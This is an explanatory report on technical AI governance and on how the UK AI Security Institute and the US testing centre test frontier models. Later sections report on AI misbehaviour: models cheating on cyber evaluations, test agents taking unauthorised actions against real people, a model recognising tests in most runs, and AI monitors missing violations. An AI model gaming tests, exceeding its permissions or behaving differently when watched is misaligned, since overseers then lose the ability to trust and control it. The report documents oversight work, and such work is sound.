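# Where technical AI governance research is done and how the institution shapes it

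## What is technical AI governance, and who does it?

Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tool-building that helps societies govern artificial intelligence. Typical work includes testing what a model can do, measuring the computing power used to train it, and finding ways to check a company's claims about it. This work belongs to computer science, engineering and mathematics. AI governance as a whole covers the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI, so it also includes law, economics, political science and philosophy.

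*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a long survey, is the standard account of the field. It defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI" and lists 101 example research questions. It excludes work that directly makes AI systems safer, more robust or more capable. It includes computer security, though Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that much of that work could also count as safety research.

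The survey grew out of a complaint that lawmakers were writing rules that depended on techniques nobody had shown to work. For instance, policymakers in several jurisdictions had embraced watermarking, which hides a signal in a text or image to mark it as machine-made, although it was unclear whether existing methods could do what they wanted. *Position* (June 2024), a paper subtitled "Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance", had already called for research to make current regulatory proposals workable and for closer collaboration between researchers and policymakers.

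Reuel and colleagues say the field has three functions. The first is to identify where governance is needed. For example, someone who tracks progress in AI video generation can warn early of convincing deepfakes. The second is to inform choices between governance options, since technical details may determine whether a registration scheme or a disclosure rule would work better. The third is to improve the options themselves by designing mechanisms for enforcement or compliance. For example, a reliable way to test a model without seeing its internals would make outside audits more thorough.

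"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" classifies work in the field by target and capacity. Targets are the parts of an AI system that governance can act on: data, compute (the chips and the processing they do), models and algorithms, and deployment (the system in use). Capacities are what someone governing AI needs to be able to do with those targets.

| Capacity | Meaning | Example problem | Target in the example |
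|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating systems and their effects | Predicting how a system will affect society once people use it | Deployment |
| Access | Letting outsiders study systems and data | Letting an auditor query a training dataset without exposing private records | Data |
| Verification | Checking a specific claim | Confirming where an exported chip is | Compute |
| Security | Preventing theft, tampering and misuse | Stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Models and algorithms |
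| Operationalization | Turning goals and laws into technical requirements | Choosing the measurable property that brings a model under a rule | All four |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Tracking the industry and its effects | Estimating the energy that training and running models consume | All four |

Some of these aims conflict. Wide access to a model makes it harder to secure, and chip monitoring that exposes a secret training run could also be used to spy on legitimate users. Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools hypothetical and do not claim that anyone can build them.

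### Evaluation, training compute and verification

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes several kinds. The simplest is a set of questions that software marks. In agent tasks, the model uses tools to work through a long job, such as attacking a practice computer network. In red-teaming, experts try to defeat a model's safeguards by hand. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform with the model than without it.

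When a model fails a behavioural test, the tester cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. Test results therefore give only a lower bound on what the model can do. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, as a customer does, while white-box access includes the model's weights and internal workings. White-box access may help because examining a model's internals might reveal abilities it does not display, though Reuel and colleagues described such methods as largely untested in practice.

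Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

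That number can have legal consequences. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. An American executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The hypothetical model above would meet the European threshold but would have fallen short of the American one. The measure appeals to lawmakers because developers can calculate it before testing the model, but it is a rough proxy for danger. A small model with well-chosen training can outperform a larger one, and it is unclear which steps in building a system should count towards the total.

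Unlike evaluation, verification starts from a claim. For example, finding out what data went into a model is an evaluation problem, while confirming a developer's statement that it trained the model on a particular dataset is a verification problem.

Checking where chips are is a good example, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and smugglers evade the restrictions. One proposal is for trusted servers to send a chip a challenge and time its reply. No signal travels faster than the speed of light, c, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip is within ct/2 of the server. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area further.

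Claims about training are harder to check. In one scheme, the developer saves digital fingerprints of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the training run, and a neutral computing cluster checks that the recorded steps produce those weights. This is difficult because training involves randomness and both sides must trust the cluster. Researchers are still working on such problems. In April 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university group, published papers on fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves an AI cluster and on verifiable chip manufacturing.

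### Who does the work

The 2025 survey lists authors from universities, think tanks, nonprofits and a few companies, but none from a government institute. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also employ technical AI governance researchers. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) compares their papers with those of leading universities, but this report compares institutions outside the developers. The usual argument for outside research is that developers should not assess their own work. Reuel and colleagues add that companies may lack the capacity or incentive to do all the research needed.

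The table gives the typical arrangement for each kind of outside body. Individual organisations depart from it.

| Type | Legal status | Main source of money | Power to compel access to models | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Part of a ministry or agency, often without its own statute | Public budget | Usually none; developers cooperate by agreement | The institute and its parent department |
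| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Public authority that enforces a statute | Public budget | Yes, within the statute's limits | The authority, under its confidentiality rules |
| State-affiliated body | Public institute or state-backed laboratory | Largely the state | Usually none of its own | Its leadership, sometimes a ministry |
| Think tank | Usually a nonprofit | Grants, donations, government contracts | None | Its own reviewers; sometimes the client |
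| Research nonprofit | Charity or nonprofit company | Mostly philanthropic grants | None | Its staff and board; sometimes a developer that supplied access |
| University group | Part of a university | Research grants and gifts | None | The researchers, subject to any funding or access agreement |

Think tanks and research nonprofits often have the same legal form, but a think tank writes mainly for policymakers, while a research nonprofit mainly designs and runs studies. Of the bodies in the table, only the regulator can normally demand to see a model. The others need the developer's consent unless they study only commercial products and models with public weights. Developers have reasons to refuse, including trade secrets, users' privacy, legal uncertainty and the risk of misuse.

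These arrangements may affect research in four ways. One is by influencing which questions people study. interface, a European think tank that employed one of the survey's authors, published a summary of the survey, also called *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. The summary urged safety institutes and the AI Office to do in-house research beyond their "current focus on performing evaluations". If that description was fair, the public bodies were concentrating on one part of the field.

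An institution's pay, vetting rules and resources also affect whom it can hire. Computing power is one such resource, and the evidence on how much it matters is mixed. Reuel and colleagues cite one study in which most academic researchers did not see compute as their main constraint, and others in which a shortage of it kept academics out of frontier research. Both findings could be true if academics choose problems that they can study with the compute they have.

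The third effect is on publication, meaning what researchers may release and in how much detail. Much research is never published. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, which covered mainly public work, estimated that it captured at best about 70% of the research on many of its questions. The last effect is on policy uptake, meaning the use of a result in a law, rule, standard, official decision or company commitment. Uptake is hard to trace because an official who acts on a private briefing leaves no citation.

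### An illustration: does this model help a novice make a biological weapon?

The following illustration draws on real studies to suggest how different bodies would handle the same question. The studies used different tasks and models, so they are not a controlled comparison.

Developers themselves test whether AI models help novices reconstruct viruses. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Reflection's own model or a rival, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus on paper. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier. Such a sample can easily miss a real effect, so the conclusion is stronger than the evidence, and an outside body would have good reason to test the question again.

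**A government institute** can get models from developers by agreement and brief ministers in private. The UK's AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks and did not compare named models. Before the report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as AISI's first public overview, after two years of testing.

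Transformer's news story *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* gave this wider audience the result as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probabilities. If one in ten people had succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three succeeding with a model, which is 3.4 times as likely.

Government laboratories can also recruit study participants from their own staff. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study whose participants were Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of laboratory bench work.

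**A research nonprofit** has no such workforce or official standing, but it can spend a long time on one experiment and publish the method. The closest example is a trial by the research group Active Site, with a co-author from the nonprofit METR. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that model the steps of building a virus. All had internet access, and half also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, which presumably required the developers' cooperation.

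In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written for general readers, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

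The trial was also subject to some outside influence. An advisory board assessed the ethical risks and authorised publication, and two funders each had a seat on it. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

**A university group** would more likely build a test that other researchers can reuse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks. The example is imperfect because the Oxford and Berkeley researchers worked with colleagues from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, but the team did take the study to an academic audience at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

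**A think tank** would probably work without a laboratory. It might run a planning exercise on paper, such as the 2024 one by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the American think tank RAND, which Hong and colleagues cite. Or it might use other people's results to work out how much uplift should oblige a developer to add safeguards, and who should check. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, a think tank that specialises in AI governance, lists risk management, including frameworks for third-party compliance reviews, among its main lines of work. This kind of analysis needs no special access to a model, but it depends on what others have published.

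An analyst attempting it in spring 2026 would have found that AI had large effects on written and computer-based tasks but no significant effect on completing the work at the bench. Much of that gap probably exists because describing a procedure is easier than carrying it out. All the figures were also for models already behind the frontier. But as Transformer noted, AISI's report mentions internal studies in which novices with AI help succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, which seems to conflict with Active Site's finding. AISI said it aimed to release more of its laboratory results later. Until it did, the analyst could not compare the two sets of experiments, whereas an official inside the British government could at least have asked to see both.

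## What does the UK government gain from doing its own AI safety research?

Much of what the UK government gets from AISI is private knowledge. The institute tests models before the public can use them, advises ministers, and employs researchers who can judge companies' claims about their own systems. It also gives away research and software that people in other countries use. But the government must compete with AI companies for staff while depending on them for access to models. In 2026 it also had to answer for an incident in AISI's tests.

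### From taskforce to directorate

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million to bring AI researchers into the civil service. Ministers launched AISI at the AI Safety Summit that November, and a few months later it had about two dozen researchers. Its founding tasks included testing models before and after release and doing basic safety research.

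The AI Security Institute had about 200 staff by June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advert *Director AISI*. Two equal leaders run it, a Chief Research Officer who leads on science and a Director who leads on policy, national security and operations. According to the companion advert, *Chief Research Officer*, the research leader chooses the technical focus and must produce findings relevant to government decisions. The research leader also advises ministers directly, so ministers work closely with the person who chooses the research questions.

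The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister could reorganise or close it without asking Parliament. On its home page, AISI offers recruits "substantial funding and computing resources" but doesn't say how much. It does publicise the £27 million behind its Alignment Project, which supports more than 60 outside research teams, though partners supply some of that money.

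The research agenda covers cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, alignment, control and societal resilience. Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend, and control means limiting the damage if it doesn't. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was recruiting for cyber and chemical-biological teams under the heading "Risks", and for alignment and red-team posts under "Solutions". It was also hiring for a human influence team, which studies how AI affects what people believe and do.

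### What the new name changed

In February 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. It said AISI would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech.

AISI's work before and after the name change suggests a smaller shift than that. In October 2024 it had four priorities: misuse for weapons and cyber-attacks, effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. Most of this was already security research. The team studying effects on society had also begun to consider criminal misuse before the name changed.

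Crime then became more prominent. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its posts, lists later work on fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But researchers also kept studying subjects that fit awkwardly under "security", such as whether chatbots misinform voters, whether models flatter their users, and whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study of how much AI speeds up ordinary office work. Bias is the subject most likely to have been dropped, since no post listed in the index since the change has it in the title.

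### How a pre-deployment test works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes the testing procedure in detail. The institute has tightened its security since then, but the paper remains a good guide to what a test involves.

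AISI starts work before it has the model. It looks for systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. Researchers then write the tests, choose what to compare the results with, and draft the report, including the form its headline claims will take. AISI likens this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a method before seeing the data. Preparing this way saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Researchers leave the exact prompts open because they can tune them only once they have the model.

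Next comes secrecy. AISI gives each main developer a code name and each exercise another, and only staff on a named list see the sensitive material.

The developer then provides access. AISI argues that testers need more access than a customer gets. In its view, they need both the version meant for release and a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests, and they need to be able to switch safeguards off and train the model further. Suppose the release version refuses 95 of 100 dangerous questions, and the helpful-only version answers 80 of the same 100 correctly. The first result tells the tester about the safeguards, and the second shows what someone who defeated them could obtain. AISI also wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, because a developer with a record of the questions could train later models on them, even by accident.

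Testing proceeds in tiers, and a worrying result in one triggers the next. AISI called these tiers a work in progress.

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Add manual attempts to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards and some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
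| Elevated | Add full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

Testers try to bring out the model's best performance by rewording prompts, giving it tools or training it on similar tasks. They tune these methods on one set of tasks and score the model on another, since using the same tasks for both would exaggerate its ability. They then compare the scores with those of people and earlier models.

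AISI aims to report its findings privately to the developer before release. It cannot block a release, so the developer may strengthen a safeguard, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. Officials and ministers can learn of the results too. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings related to national security, so the government may sometimes know things about a model that it hesitates to share with the developer.

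AISI publishes a summary last, if at all. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In spring 2026, AISI published results from cyber tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. AISI does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too immature.

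The obvious weakness is that testing a model through all three tiers could take more than a month, and a company close to a launch may not want to wait. AISI has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar version of the model, but nobody has settled how similar it must be.

The procedure does seem to find real problems. In their opinion article *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. They take this from DSIT's annual report, so it is the ministry's account of its own institute, and the count is little guide to how serious the flaws were.

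### What the research has found

Some of AISI's best-known research did not depend on secret access. Its study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, included three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt made them up to 27% more so. Personalising the argument and using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

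A government that watches only the largest models could miss the most persuasive ones. A university with enough money could have run much the same study. AISI contributed a budget for very large samples and a reason to choose the question.

The 2026 comparison of open and closed models is closer to what a security ministry needs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps control of it. AISI tested both kinds on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

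Officials can use this as a rough planning rule. If a closed model with a worrying cyber ability came out in January, they might expect an open equivalent between May and August. The rule is based on two models and one subject, and the next gap could be shorter or longer. Still, it would help someone preparing defences more than a league table of scores would.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also tracks change over a longer period. Models completed about one in ten of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by 2025. AISI can track this change because it has tested successive models since 2023, which a team with a short grant would struggle to do.

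AISI also studies why such numbers might mislead. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. A separate study found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, and that raising the limit changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve. A score may therefore be too low because testers limited computing power, or too high because the model cheated. Officials need to know this before they rely on a developer's own results, and it is hard to learn without running tests.

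### Inspect

AISI writes its tests in Inspect, software it built for its own use and released for free in April 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset holds the tasks and, where possible, the right answers. A solver controls how the model attempts the tasks, for instance by giving it a single prompt or letting it use tools over many steps. A scorer marks the result by checking it against a known answer or having another model apply a marking guide.

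For example, a test might require an agent to find a hidden file on a practice computer. The dataset describes the computer and contains the secret text in the file. The solver lets the agent type commands until it answers or runs out of attempts, and the scorer checks whether its answer matches the text. A researcher can test another model without changing anything else, which makes results easier to compare.

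Inspect can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, which the AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment that limits the agent's access to outside systems. How well the sandbox isolates the agent depends on how the testers set it up and whether they deliberately give the agent an internet connection.

Since 2024 AISI has added dozens of ready-made evaluations to Inspect, along with tools for reading the long transcripts that agents produce. In June 2026 it released more of its internal software in an "engineering playbook". Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Inspect is used by several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States. They want it to become the standard for companies that do testing as well, partly because British firms would then have staff trained on the same tools.

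Inspect gives the UK government influence that does not depend on a developer's permission. If other testers build on it, AISI's ideas about how to run an evaluation spread too. But shared software can also spread mistakes, and agreement between two institutes is weaker evidence when both have used the same test and scorer.

### Hiring against the AI companies

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to recruitment. The Director's post offered £100,000 to £162,500 in June 2026. Most of the technical jobs AISI advertised in 2025 offered between £65,000 and £145,000, including a special allowance for technical skills. These are high salaries for the civil service, but AI companies pay more and can also offer shares. The government does offer a generous pension, contributing another £28,970 a year on a salary of £100,000.

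AISI attracts experts mainly through the work itself and early access to models. Despite its lower pay, it has hired senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The other problem was hiring speed. Civil service jobs normally go through open competition, which can take months, while candidates in this field expect to start work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution. The Commission regulates civil service hiring and may exempt appointments from open competition under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act when the needs of the service justify it.

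AISI approached the Commission in 2024. They devised "Class Approvals", which let AISI make a few appointments within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates still faced several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report on how it used the scheme. After monitoring the results, the Commission expanded the scheme and offered it to other organisations.

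Such exemptions could allow favouritism, so the Civil Service Commission publishes the senior appointments it approves. Its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes AISI's Head of Testing, whom the Commission approved for 24 months. The public can see who got the most senior jobs, but not who else might have applied.

Exemptions of this kind last for a fixed period, so they bring some turnover. A researcher on a two-year term may leave just as a long study produces results, but may also be more willing to try government work. Nationality rules also limit the pool of candidates. The Director's post was broadly open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to some Europeans and Turks, which excluded most American and Chinese researchers.

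AISI's leadership has changed often. Its former director Ollie Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025, according to Dunton's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (2026). Adam Beaumont was Director by December 2025. In September 2026 Jade Leung, who helped found the institute, left her full-time posts as AISI's Chief Technology Officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would stay on as Vice-Chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. By November two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, were writing to the Prime Minister on AISI's behalf.

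When Ilott moved into the senior management of AISI's parent department, he took his knowledge of AISI with him and could presumably explain its work to the people who decide budgets. But relations with developers depend partly on personal trust, and each new leader has to rebuild some of it.

### Two interruptions in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unauthorised action against real people outside the test. It disclosed the incident in August. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the agents caused no real-world harm but treats the incident as serious.

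The AI Security Institute (AISI) had given the agents internet access so they would have the tools a real attacker has. A sealed test environment is safer but may reveal less about what a model could do outside it. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, lists three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, and AISI then resumed most of its evaluations.

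This incident complicates the case for state testing, even though companies had similar ones. A government that runs dangerous experiments takes on some of the risk it set out to measure, and a public body has to explain itself when something goes wrong. AISI published an incident report and later an analysis of the models' behaviour, which other testers could learn from.

The second interruption was a White House request, reported by Politico on 24 September, that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason for the American review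 to come first: "Because they're American companies".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried the news from Reuters, said developers could again share models with AISI before release. The loss of access is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the newspaper reports of the decision and of its reversal, so the real interruption may have been somewhat longer or shorter.

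AISI's standard tests take one to two weeks, so a seventeen-day gap could cover the whole testing period for a new model. The White House was not the only source of trouble. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

AISI had no legal means of resisting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Parliament would have to pass a law before a company could be compelled to share a model, and they conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. Their advice is sensible as a precaution. Without early access, AISI could still test released models, study open ones and maintain Inspect. But it would know little more about new models than a well-funded nonprofit does, and the government would lose its chance to have flaws fixed before launch.

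### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter about companies using AI to develop their next models. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published the letter that afternoon. Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned him there, posted the transcript.

*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces passages in which the directors wrote that there was evidence that this use of AI was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They also believed, again with great uncertainty, that if nothing changed, AI could improve too quickly for people to supervise and control it.

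The German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises the evidence in the letter, some of which comes from companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers now directed almost six eight-hour days of AI work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. The nonprofit METR estimated from internal data that this use of AI was making models improve about twice as fast.

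AISI added results from its own tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. A model that can recognise a test might behave better during it, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use. The letter also covered the use of AI to supervise AI. When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's conduct, it missed 19% of the known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

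The company figures warrant some caution because "leading" research is a loose term and an hour of an agent's work is not necessarily worth an hour of a person's. AISI's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, also qualifies the forecast, explaining that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Much of this evidence came from outside government, and a think tank could have assembled some of it. But AISI could add its own tests, and its directors could give the Prime Minister a judgement that he read to Parliament a day later. Burnham used the occasion to propose four principles: human control, transparency from developers, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He said they also drew on his conversations with AI companies and other leaders, so they can't be credited to AISI alone.

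The letter also raised a problem for AISI's main line of work. According to ai-monitor, it warned that companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester sees them, and may never release some of them. A test just before public release would then come after the model had helped to build its successor.

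## How have changes of administration and leadership affected the US testing centre?

AISI's American counterpart has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department founded it in November 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has always belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and it tested models under both administrations. But in 2026 it lost two directors in about three months, and its staff were then told to report informally to the White House.

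### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

When the Commerce Department announced the institute's leadership team, Secretary Gina Raimondo said the institute aimed to write safety and security guidelines, work with civil society and business, and cooperate closely with allies. The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), an online reference page. It conducted joint tests with AISI later that year. NIST also published the institute's draft guidelines on the misuse of AI models.

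The institute remained in place after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left and later joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). In February, news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and Fortune (2025) judged the institute "effectively done for". A former senior Commerce official told Axios (2025) that the short-term harm might be small, but that it would be dangerous later for the government to know less about the most powerful models.

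In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute but, as NIST (2025) announced, kept it within NIST. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his explanation: "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." His complaint was odd because the institute's guidelines were voluntary and it had no power to stop a release.

SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported that under its new mission CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

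| Name | Stated purpose | Examples of work |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to June 2025 | Guidelines for safety and security; cooperation with civil society, business and allies | Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AISI; draft guidelines on misuse |
| CAISI, June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Contact point for industry; voluntary standards; tests for security risks; competition with China | Evaluations of Chinese models; tests of unreleased American models; guidance on benchmarks |
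| CAISSI, since autumn 2026 | Much the same as CAISI's, with "SI" in place of "AI" | Guidance on incidents involving AI agents; draft guidance on uplift studies |

The purpose of the centre's international work changed more than its testing did. Raimondo had spoken of working "in lockstep with our allies". The current mission, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring that the United States dominates international standards. These tasks are closer to trade policy than to laboratory work. CAISI still worked with AISI, and NIST lists a joint project by the two among its news.

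### Chinese models, cyber-attacks and biology

CAISI published evaluations of several DeepSeek models in September 2025. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, so CAISI did not need their developers' permission to test them and had no trade secrets to protect when it published the results.

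These evaluations had a political use. In a June letter, Senator Budd (2026) cited the first DeepSeek evaluation and called the capacity to evaluate frontier AI increasingly critical. But CAISI was supposed to promote American AI while comparing it with Chinese AI, so it had an interest in the outcome. That is a good reason to want a second opinion, though it doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong. AISI has run its own cyber tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which provide one.

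Cyber and biological testing has continued through the centre's name changes. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six technical teams as of April 2026, including one for cyber and one for chemical and biological risks. CAISI's mission calls for a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably handle classified testing.

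The word "demonstrable" has not stopped CAISI from working on AI systems that escape human control, a subject critics often call speculative. In October 2026, it published guidance on the subject with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). By then, AISI and several developers had reported incidents of this kind during tests.

The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. AISI's July incident would probably meet the definition. The guidance also covers near-misses, in which nothing got out of control but easily could have.

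It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test capable agents. Before a test, organisations should give agents only the access they need, preferably with a list of permitted network connections, and build a way to stop them quickly. During the test, organisations should watch for unexpected activity. If an incident occurs, they should preserve the evidence, shut the activity down and check the containment before restarting. They should then inform the people affected, the government and the public.

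The guidance calls all of these systems "super intelligence", or SI. The term usually means AI that far surpasses people, but it has little technical meaning here. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains that an executive order had told the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". So the centre's latest name does not mean it has stopped studying ordinary models.

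### What NIST provides

NIST's main contribution is expertise in measurement. In a recent publication, it argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. Suppose an AI model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the model's score on the larger set runs from about 61% to 79%, so a rival that scored 75% might be no better. But if the evaluator cares only about those 100 questions, there is no sampling error, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the model giving different answers on different runs.

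CAISI applied this thinking to AI testing in general. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to tests that software can run and mark. CAISSI followed with a draft on measuring uplift in November 2026. Shared methods would make biological results such as AISI's and Active Site's easier to compare.

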